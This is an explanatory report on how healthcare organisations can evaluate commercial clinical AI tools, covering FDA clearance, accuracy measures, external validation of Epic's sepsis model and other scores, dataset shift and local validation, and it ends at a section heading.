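# Evaluating commercial AI tools before a healthcare organisation buys them: local validation, vendor transparency and lock-in

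## What off-the-shelf clinical AI tools are and who checks them

Clinical AI tools are software that uses statistical or machine-learning models to help care for patients or run a hospital. Some estimate the chance that a patient will get worse, some mark suspicious areas on a scan, and others listen to a consultation and write the note. Some hospitals build their own, but most tools on the market are off-the-shelf, meaning a vendor develops a product once and sells it to many organisations. Those organisations' patients, equipment and staff may differ a good deal from the ones the vendor had in mind.

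A buyer therefore needs to know whether the tool works on its own patients, what the vendor will disclose about how it built and tested the tool, how far staff can adapt it, and what it would cost to leave the vendor. Most published evidence on these questions comes from the United States.

### The main kinds of product

Risk scores are the oldest kind of off-the-shelf clinical AI tool. They are usually built into the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' records, and are calculated from data staff have already entered there. The Epic Sepsis Model, which the EHR company Epic supplies to its customers, uses vital signs, laboratory results and other entries to score each inpatient's likelihood of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Other scores estimate the risk of a fall or of readmission after discharge.

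Image-reading software works on scans, X-rays and pathology slides. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026), covering one week in October, included a newly cleared product that estimates fractional flow reserve from a CT scan of the heart's arteries. Fractional flow reserve is a measure of how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow, which cardiologists otherwise obtain by threading a wire into the artery.

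Text-generating assistants are newer and have spread fastest. The most common is the ambient scribe, which records the clinician's conversation with the patient and drafts a note for the clinician to correct. Microsoft's DAX Copilot is one of the best known. Similar software drafts discharge summaries, replies to patients' messages and requests for an insurer's approval.

Billing and scheduling tools do not guide treatment directly. A typical scheduling tool predicts which patients will miss their appointments, so the clinic can send reminders or double-book the slot. Other tools estimate whether a patient will pay a bill, or suggest billing codes from the chart. They still deserve scrutiny, because a model that leads a clinic to double-book certain patients will make those patients wait longer.

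EHR companies such as Epic and Oracle Health, specialist firms such as the scribe company Abridge, and large technology companies such as Microsoft compete to sell clinical AI tools. *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation* (Pennic, 2026) describes an Oracle product that adds voice-driven search, patient summaries and bedside charting to Oracle's own record system. Outside firms often reach hospitals through an EHR company's marketplace. According to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Yang and Graetz, 2026), Epic's marketplace listed 12 ambient scribes in June 2025, and three of them (DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor) made up more than 80% of installations at hospitals using Epic.

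### How many hospitals use them, and from whom

The best adoption figures come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey. ONC, the US government's health-IT office, reported that 71% of hospitals in the 2024 survey used predictive AI integrated with their EHR, up from 66% a year earlier. Of those hospitals, 80% had models from their EHR developer, 52% had models from a third party and 50% had built some themselves. Hospitals could name more than one source.

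Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of the 2,203 hospitals in the 2025 round used AI of some kind. Generative AI, the kind that produces text, was in use at 77% of hospitals, and predictive AI at 69%.

| Share of users with tools from each source | EHR developer | Third party | Self-developed |
|---|---|---|---|
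| Predictive AI, 2024 | 80% | 52% | 50% |
| Predictive AI, 2025 | 74% | 68% | 55% |
| Generative AI, 2025 | 61% | 85% | 29% |

The 2024 and 2025 figures are not directly comparable. The 2024 figures cover only tools integrated with the EHR and exclude hospitals that answered "don't know", whereas the 2025 figures include tools outside the EHR and count "don't know" as non-use. The apparent fall in predictive AI from 71% to 69% is therefore not evidence that hospitals abandoned it, and some of the third-party gain may come from the wider question. For generative AI, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports 31.5% use in 2024. The closer match in 2025 is the 61% of hospitals with generative AI inside the EHR, which is still nearly double the 2024 figure.

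Where hospitals get their AI tools depends on the task. Among hospitals that used AI to draft replies to patients' messages, 77% relied solely on their EHR developer, as did 67% of those that used it for discharge summaries. Among those that used AI to help read images, 73% used only sources other than their EHR developer. Richwine and colleagues suggest a technical reason, which is that many generative tools depend less than predictive ones on the structured data in the record. An AI scribe, for example, mainly needs audio of the consultation. They also suspect that "self-developed" mostly means adjustments to commercial models, such as writing prompts, so the 55% and 29% in the table probably overstate how many hospitals build tools from scratch.

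Hospitals' use of AI varies widely with ownership and record system. In ONC's 2024 figures, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Among hospitals using the leading EHR vendor, 90% used it, compared with 50% of other hospitals. In 2025, hospitals using Epic were still about 20 percentage points more likely to use either kind of AI after Richwine and colleagues adjusted for size, finances and other characteristics.

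In these surveys, one person answers for the whole hospital and reports whether it has a tool, not how many of its clinicians use it. Yang and Graetz counted a hospital as an adopter if its parent health system had installed or was installing a scribe. This gave an adoption rate of 62.6% among Epic hospitals in June 2025, which may overstate actual use. Hospital surveys may also understate use, because clinicians may use tools that no hospital bought. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that more than 80% of 1,692 physicians used AI professionally, double the share in 2023, and that nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care.

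### What device clearance establishes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. By September 2026 it had authorised more than 1,600 AI devices (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). MedTech Dive counted a record 331 authorisations in 2025. Most are for radiology.

Nearly all of them took the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. The new product must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any difference in technology must raise no new kind of safety question and leave the product as safe and effective as the predicate. A product with no predicate can take the De Novo route if its risk is low or moderate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which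 requires the most evidence.

Clearance means that the FDA has examined the manufacturer's claims for a stated use and that the manufacturer has taken on legal duties, including reporting serious harms. When the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices held 950 entries, AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* quoted the agency as saying that its review covered overall safety and effectiveness, with "an evaluation of appropriate study diversity".

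A hospital often cannot tell from public documents whether the patients a tool was tested on resembled its own. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers the FDA's summaries for 691 devices cleared up to 2023, of which 96.7% came through the 510(k) pathway. Only 53.3% of the summaries reported a study, and six of those studies were randomised trials. Where a summary gave a sample size, the median was 300. Only 4.5% of the summaries described the demographic make-up of the people tested. The FDA sees a longer, confidential file, so a summary that reports little does not prove that little testing was done.

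Some products reach the market with no new clinical testing. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that manufacturers reported no such testing for 22.8% of cleared orthopaedic devices, relying instead on similarity to a predicate device. For another 68.6%, they reported a retrospective analysis, in which they ran the software on existing cases.

Evidence that these tools improve patient outcomes is rarer still. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) searched trial registries and publications for every AI device cleared up to December 2025. It linked 34 devices to a registered prospective trial and three to a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions, which it describes as a profound gap in validation. The figure needs care because 510(k) does not require outcome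 data, and a tool that accurately measures a narrowed artery can be useful without its own mortality trial if doctors already treat patients based on that measurement. But if a vendor claims that its tool saves lives or shortens hospital stays, clearance is not evidence for that claim.

The European counterpart is the CE mark, which a manufacturer uses to declare that its product meets the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017. For most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, a notified body (an organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices) must first examine the manufacturer's quality system and clinical evidence. Like clearance, this assessment covers the product in general, not its performance at a given hospital. The Regulation requires manufacturers to publish a summary of the clinical evidence only for implants and the highest-risk class, so buyers of most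 AI software have to ask for it.

### Why many tools in the record system skip device review

Billing and scheduling software falls outside device law because it has no medical purpose. Vendors generally sell scribes as documentation aids, on the footing that the clinician reviews and signs the note. Risk scores are harder to place, and their status depends on a law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, in which Congress removed some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

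1. It does not process a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern from a monitor such as an ECG.
2. It works on ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

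The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document in force since January, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The FDA considers that a tool for urgent decisions cannot meet the last one, because the clinician has no time to check its reasoning and people under time pressure tend to over-trust automated advice. It therefore lists as devices an alert that detects sepsis or stroke, software that watches hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for signs of deterioration, and a model that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure.

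The FDA gives software more leeway when the decision is less urgent. It has long treated software that gives a single specific answer, rather than a list of options, as a device. It now says it will not enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. One example is a score that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same score predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it remains a device under FDA oversight.

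Commentators disagree about how much the FDA's revised guidance changed. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), sees no fundamental deregulatory shift, while the insurer Medmarc, in *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, sees a significant relaxation. The effect depends on the product. Little has changed for sepsis alarms, but the change is substantial for long-range risk scores, because the 2022 version of the guidance treated a risk score for a specific disease as a device output.

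Some of the most widely used EHR tools appear to meet the definition of a medical device, but the vendor first decides whether its own product is exempt, and files nothing with the FDA if it concludes that it is. A deterioration score that appears as a number in a patient list, with no alarm, is easier to defend as exempt than one that pages a nurse. A buyer can ask for the clearance number. If there is none, the vendor should explain which exemption it relies on, and the buyer should assume that no regulator has checked the tool's accuracy. Separate federal rules have governed what EHR developers disclose about such models, but they do not involve any government testing.

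The answer to the fourth condition can show what the vendor has not disclosed. The FDA describes a hypothetical tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The tool fails the condition because the vendor discloses neither its inputs nor whether the test cases were independent of the training cases.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, by contrast, lists prediction and prognosis among the medical purposes that make a product a device, so a sepsis score would normally need a CE mark.

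The FDA is still developing its position on generative AI tools. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess them before and after sale (FDA, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027 include more AI guidance.

### The basic measures of accuracy

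Vendors quote measures of accuracy whether or not a regulator has looked at the tool, and buyers need to know what they can and cannot learn from each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sepsis tool scores 1,000 inpatients, 100 of whom have sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool raises an alert | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alert | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

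*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the tool flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition that the tool does not flag: 810 of 900, or 90%. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition: 80 of 170, or 47%. The PPV determines how often a nurse who answers an alert finds a false alarm.

Now take the same tool to a hospital where only 20 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, and let sensitivity and specificity stay exactly as they were. The tool catches 16 of the 20. It also flags 10% of the 980 patients without sepsis, which is 98 people. The PPV is 16 of 114, or 14%. Staff at the first hospital answer about two alerts for each real case, and staff at the second about seven. In general, with *p* as the share of patients who have the condition,

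PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

As *p* shrinks, false alarms increasingly outnumber true ones in the denominator. A PPV in a vendor's brochure therefore means little unless the buyer also knows how common the condition was among the patients used to calculate it.

These figures also depend on the *threshold*, the score above which the tool raises an alert. Lowering it catches more cases but produces more false alarms, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. A vendor can make either number look good by choosing the threshold, and a hospital that sets a different one will get different results from the same model.

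The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require that choice. Pairing each of the 100 patients who have sepsis with each of the 900 who do not gives 90,000 pairs. The AUROC is the share of these in which the patient with sepsis has the higher score, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC measures only ranking, so it can be the same at the two hospitals above even if one has three times as many alerts per real case as the other.

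A model can rank patients well and still predict risks that are too high or too low, which is a failure of *calibration*. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 have the condition. If a faulty update halved every patient's predicted risk, the order of the patients and hence the AUROC would stay the same, but a hospital that acts on any risk above 20% would miss everyone whose predicted risk had been between 20% and 40%.

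## Why a vendor's reported accuracy may not hold at another hospital

A vendor usually calculates sensitivity, PPV and AUROC on patients from the few hospitals whose records it used to build the tool. To check whether those figures hold for other patients, researchers run the finished model on patients from another place or time and compare its scores with the patients' outcomes. This is called external validation, and the best-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model.

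### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted entries from a patient's record and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that Epic had developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic told its customers that the AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83, and by 2021 hundreds of American hospitals were using the model.

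That year, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published what they described as the first independent test. They checked the model's scores from 38,455 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019 against a definition of sepsis close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%. The AUROC was 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

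At Michigan's alert threshold, a score of 6, the tool raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations and still missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709). Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gave the PPV as 12%, so staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If they reassessed patients at every high score to catch sepsis developing within four hours, they would need 109 assessments for each case.

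Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients the tool missed. An alert is most useful when clinicians have not yet acted, but the tool flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

Epic disputed the findings. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quoted the company as saying that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and had left out the tuning a hospital should do before going live. An Epic spokesperson said in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* that in real-time use the model would probably have identified the 183 patients, whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

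The threshold of 6 cannot explain the low AUROC, and the tool would have missed even more cases with a higher one. Epic's recommended range also included 6. Epic's point about the 183 patients is fairer, though the tool flagged 6,971 hospitalisations to find them, or about 38 for each patient.

Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the leaders of the Michigan study, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that a definition based on billing codes was imprecise and not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients. Epic replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that sepsis has no single accepted definition, and that the current international consensus definition, Sepsis-3,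 did not exist when it developed its first model. Epic adopted Sepsis-3 for version 2.

Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the tool to a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. Outcomes matter more than accuracy, but a hospital that installs an alert often also changes how its staff respond to sepsis, so a fall in deaths does not show how well the model ranks patients.

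Later tests showed that the Michigan result was not an isolated one. Researchers from Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University and Washington University tested version 1 at nine networked hospitals, on more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reported that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) later obtained each hospital's AUROC for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The values ran from 0.54 to 0.72, all below the bottom of Epic's range. The two lowest came from hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and the two highest from hospitals where 4.0% and 4.8% did. The pattern was not perfect, because a hospital with a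 rate of 6.5% had an AUROC of only 0.60.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 in two county emergency departments. Sensitivity was 14.7%, positive predictive value was 7.6%, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

That last figure makes it unclear whether the model was ever ahead of the clinicians. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined this question in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020. They took each patient's highest score, then repeated the calculation with progressively fewer scores.

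| Scores that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any order that suggested treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate measurement, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Before clinicians placed any of these orders, the model ranked patients no better than chance. In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review), an Epic spokesperson said that several organisations had used the same model in other workflows and had published improvements in patient outcomes.

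### Epic's other tools

A broader review helps show whether the sepsis model was an exception. Patel and colleagues looked for every published external validation of an Epic prediction tool from January 2018 to August 2025 and found 22 studies, covering more than 2.3 million patients. Where a tool had at least two studies, they pooled the AUROCs with a random-effects model, which assumes that true accuracy differs between sites and estimates the average. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

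| Epic tool | Studies | Patients | AUROC in outside studies | Epic's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 7 | 542,983 | 0.79 (0.77–0.80) | 0.80 (0.75–0.84) |
| Sepsis model, version 1 | 3 | 922,754 | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) | 0.76–0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 145,595 | 0.70 (0.68–0.73) | 0.73 (0.73–0.74) |
| End-of-life care index | 3 | 217,885 | 0.76 (0.67–0.83) | 0.89 (0.89–0.90) |
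| Patient no-show | 2 | 93,863 | 0.62 (0.54–0.68) | 0.77 |
| Death in intensive care | 1 | 63,775 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Admission from the emergency department | 1 | 329,194 | 0.84 | none given |

The sepsis model, the readmission score and the end-of-life index fell below the ranges Epic gave. The no-show score was 0.15 below Epic's figure, a larger gap than the readmission score's, but Epic gave no range for it. The Deterioration Index, which predicts a move to intensive care or death on the ward, matched Epic's figure almost exactly, as did the intensive-care mortality score in its single study.

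The three shortfalls are not equally serious. The readmission gap is small and comes partly from one study of 467 patients receiving antibiotics by drip outside hospital, where the AUROC was 0.51. Among ordinary inpatients at three Duke hospitals, the AUROCs were 0.72, 0.72 and 0.76, about what Epic reported. The end-of-life index has a similar problem, since two of its three studies covered only cancer patients, about 2,150 in all, and had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71. The third covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over and had an AUROC of 0.82. When results differ this much, a random-effects average gives small studies nearly as much weight as large ones, so the average of 0.76 probably understates the index's performance among older people in general. Even so, 0.82 is well below the reported 0.89. Unusual patient groups don't explain the sepsis model's shortfall, since all eleven results came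 from general inpatients.

Even if a tool's average accuracy matches the vendor's figure, its accuracy at a single hospital may differ. In one study of the Deterioration Index at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system, the AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. Patel and colleagues calculated that, for each of the five pooled tools, at least 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. They also warn that researchers may be less likely to publish poor results, in which case the true averages would be lower.

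### Version 2 of the sepsis model

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaced the single formula with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Epic also let hospitals retrain the model on their own historical records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still ran version 1.

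Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. All four had retrained it before switching it on. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers found the score threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each one, then calculated the other measures at that threshold.

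| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

This time the vendor's figures held. Epic had reported AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.86, and only Michigan's was lower, by 0.01. Version 2 beat version 1 at every site, but the site mattered nearly as much as the version. Version 1 did better at its best site (0.84) than version 2 did at its worst (0.82). When Wong and colleagues counted only the scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or cultures, the AUROC fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90.

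At the chosen score, alerts were still wrong three times out of four at best, and seven times out of eight at Michigan. To find one patient who will develop sepsis in the next 12 hours, staff must work through 21 to 35 alerts. Copying another hospital's threshold is also risky. A hospital like Michigan that used Emory's threshold of 37 would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases, and a hospital like Emory that used Michigan's 14 would overwhelm its staff with alerts.

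The study may overstate version 2's performance for two reasons. All four systems retrained it, so the results do not show how it performs as Epic supplies it. It was also already sending alerts when the researchers collected their data. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 criteria, so the alerts could add to the recorded cases that the model appears to predict. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because the sites had already used version 1 for alerts and their sepsis rates did not change after the switch.

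Which scores evaluators count can also change the reported accuracy a great deal. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, calculated the accuracy of version 2 in two ways on the same 31,951 hospitalisations. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they used every score the model produced. The PPV dropped from 14.5% to 4%. A nurse who looks at a score during a shift cannot know whether it will be that patient's highest, so the lower figures are closer to what staff experience from hour to hour. The higher figures are more relevant to a hospital that only wants to identify patients for a watch list at some point in their stay.

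### Case mix

Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is now used on. The most familiar kind is a difference in case mix, which affects accuracy. Case mix means which patients a hospital treats and how ill they are.

A hospital's mix of patients affects how hard it is for a model to rank patients with sepsis above those without it. In a community emergency department, many patients without sepsis have a sprain or a minor infection, and their readings look very different from those of septic patients. In a cancer centre, many patients without sepsis have fevers, fast heart rates and abnormal blood counts because of their disease or its treatment. The model gives them higher scores too, so their scores overlap with those of septic patients and the AUROC is lower, even though the model is the same.

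Case mix affects how common a condition is, and therefore a tool's positive predictive value (PPV), so PPV can be lower at a hospital where the AUROC is higher. MetroHealth had a higher AUROC than OHSU (0.92 against 0.85) but a lower PPV (0.20 against 0.26), because sepsis was about three times as common at OHSU.

Where sepsis begins also seems to matter. Version 2 did best at Emory and MetroHealth, where most cases started in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model is better at spotting infections that patients arrive with than those that develop on the ward, which are harder to tell apart from patients' other problems. The variables linked to sepsis differ even within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95.1% of its clinical variables had a statistically significant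 link to sepsis among emergency patients, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. Some of that gap may reflect different numbers of patients, since smaller groups yield fewer significant results, but lactate was the only variable with a consistent link in all nine services.

Case mix can also change suddenly. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that in spring 2020 hospitals cancelled routine operations and had 35% fewer patients, yet daily sepsis alerts from version 1 rose by 43%. That works out at more than twice as many alerts per patient. The remaining patients were sicker, and many had an infection that did not exist when Epic built the model. Nurses at Michigan found the volume of alerts unmanageable, and the hospital paused them.

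### What counts as the outcome

A model learns to predict whatever its developer has labelled as the condition. For version 1 that label was a billing code for sepsis, which hospitals use differently. If one hospital codes sepsis readily and another only in severe cases, a model trained on the first hospital's codes will seem to raise false alarms at the second, even when the patients are identical.

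The developer must also choose a time of onset, because an early-warning tool gets credit only for scores that come before it. If the developer sets onset at the time a clinician intervened, no case can begin before somebody has noticed it. Patients whose sepsis nobody recognised are missing from the training data, though an alert would help them most.

Sepsis-3 does not depend on billing, but it still depends on clinicians' decisions. To apply it automatically, Wong and colleagues looked for signs of organ failure close in time to a suspected infection, and they took an order for cultures together with antibiotics as the sign of suspicion. A patient who received neither could not count as a case. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they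 would start antibiotics. On average they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3. A tool could therefore give a warning hours before the official onset and still be later than clinicians would want to start treatment. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that the accuracy and warning time of a locally trained model varied substantially with the definition.

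These problems are smaller when every hospital records the outcome the same way. That may partly explain why Epic's score for predicting death in intensive care remained so accurate at an outside hospital.

### Inputs that reveal what clinicians already suspect

Version 1 of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, which can cause what researchers call label leakage. Suppose a doctor sees a feverish patient at noon, suspects sepsis, and orders antibiotics. The order raises the model's next score, and at one o'clock the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation that counts every score up to one o'clock will credit the model with a correct early warning, even though the score rose because the doctor already suspected sepsis.

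Kamran and colleagues found that in 84.8% of hospitalisations with sepsis, clinicians had placed at least one relevant order before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Where antibiotics were ordered, the median order came 55 minutes before the patient met them. The AUROC fell furthest, to 0.53, when the researchers excluded all scores after the first blood culture, the clearest sign that a doctor is worried about infection.

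Leakage explains only part of the fall, because a model also has less data early in a stay. At the time of the first such order, the typical patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about clinicians' orders. When they removed the later scores, its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, and Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. The lack of early data therefore seems to account for a good part of the fall in Epic's AUROC, and leakage for much of the rest.

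Because of leakage, a vendor's reported accuracy may depend on how doctors at the development sites practised. At a hospital where doctors order cultures early and often, an order is a weaker sign of sepsis, so the model loses some of the information it used for its predictions.

### Local testing habits

Version 2's scores are erratic in the first hour after a patient arrives unless the laboratory has returned a complete blood count, a routine test that includes the white cell count. Epic advises hospitals to disregard first-hour scores produced without one. Wong and colleagues followed that advice and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arriving and had no blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of all sepsis cases at Emory, 15.4% at OHSU, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan.

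The difference depends on how quickly staff draw blood and the laboratory processes it, not on the software. It also changes what the published results mean, because the threshold at Michigan caught 60% of the cases that remained after the exclusion but only about 42% of all sepsis cases there. At Emory the corresponding figure is about 54%. Many of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill that staff needed no alert, but a hospital with slow blood tests should not expect the tool to help with the quickest cases.

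### Scanners and protocols in imaging

Dataset shift can affect image-reading software because hospitals buy scanners from different makers and choose their own settings, such as slice thickness and the timing of the contrast dye. These differences alter the pixels even when the anatomy is the same. A network trained on scans from only one make of machine can come to rely on textures specific to that make, and may then misread an ordinary scan from another.

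Neural networks can detect signs of a patient's age or race in an X-ray. If a disease was more common in one group at the training hospital, the network may use group membership to predict the disease, which makes it less accurate at a hospital where the disease follows a different pattern.

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, of which 81% were less accurate on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUROC. The paper's own review of newer CT and MRI studies found a median loss of only about 0.03, but it covered just six studies, all of which used stored scans.

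Performance sometimes dropped on measures other than the AUROC. One network for finding fractures in CT scans of the neck kept its sensitivity on an older group of trauma patients (86%, compared with 85% before), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. In a hospital that scanned 1,000 such patients, 50 of them with a fracture, the network would still find about 43 fractures, but false alarms would rise from 57 to 285. The test set was small and had equal numbers of patients with and without fractures, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

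Other tools performed almost as well on outside data. A commercial, CE-marked product that detects significant prostate cancer on MRI had an AUROC of 0.95 on its developers' data and 0.91 elsewhere. Its sensitivity fell from 96% to 95% and its specificity from 68% to 67%. The AUROC of a network that distinguishes COVID-19 from influenza on chest CT fell from 0.91 to 0.90, and the accuracy of one that classifies possible bone metastases fell by about one percentage point.

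Training data seems to explain part of the difference. The prostate and bone tools were both trained on scans from several centres. In a study of multiple sclerosis on brain MRI, a model trained on images with added artificial lesions had an AUROC of 0.93 on outside scans, compared with 0.84 without them. But the six studies each covered a different task, and some tasks may be easier to transfer than others, so the studies cannot show how much of the stability came from varied training data.

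## How to validate a predictive tool on local data

A hospital that cannot rely on figures from the vendor or another hospital has to produce its own. The order of the work matters because each step depends on the one before it, and because a team that has already seen the results will struggle to choose a definition or a threshold impartially.

In this invented example, a hospital is considering a sepsis alert and has 10,000 encounters (visits or stays) in 100 days, of which 400 (4%) involve sepsis. At the vendor's suggested threshold, the tool has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.83. It flags 240 of the 400 encounters with sepsis and misses 160. It also flags 1,632 (17%) of the 9,600 encounters without sepsis. The positive predictive value (PPV) is therefore 240 out of 1,872, or 12.8%.

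### The decision the score will change

Whether those numbers are good enough depends on what staff will do with an alert. The hospital should first write down who will see it, what that person will do differently, and how early it has to arrive to help.

*Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021) describes how MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, prepared to switch on version 1 of Epic's sepsis model. A committee of emergency doctors, infection specialists, pharmacists and informatics staff knew that the emergency department often took more than an hour to treat sepsis and had no standard team response. They therefore chose to improve time to antibiotics, and decided to send the alert to the pharmacists as well as the clinical staff.

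The harm from a false alarm also depends on the decision the tool is used for. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of software that looks for 124 kinds of finding on chest X-rays at seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester. The software would only decide which X-rays radiologists read first, so a false alarm moves a healthy patient up the queue. A hospital should tolerate fewer false sepsis alerts, because they can lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

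### The outcome definition

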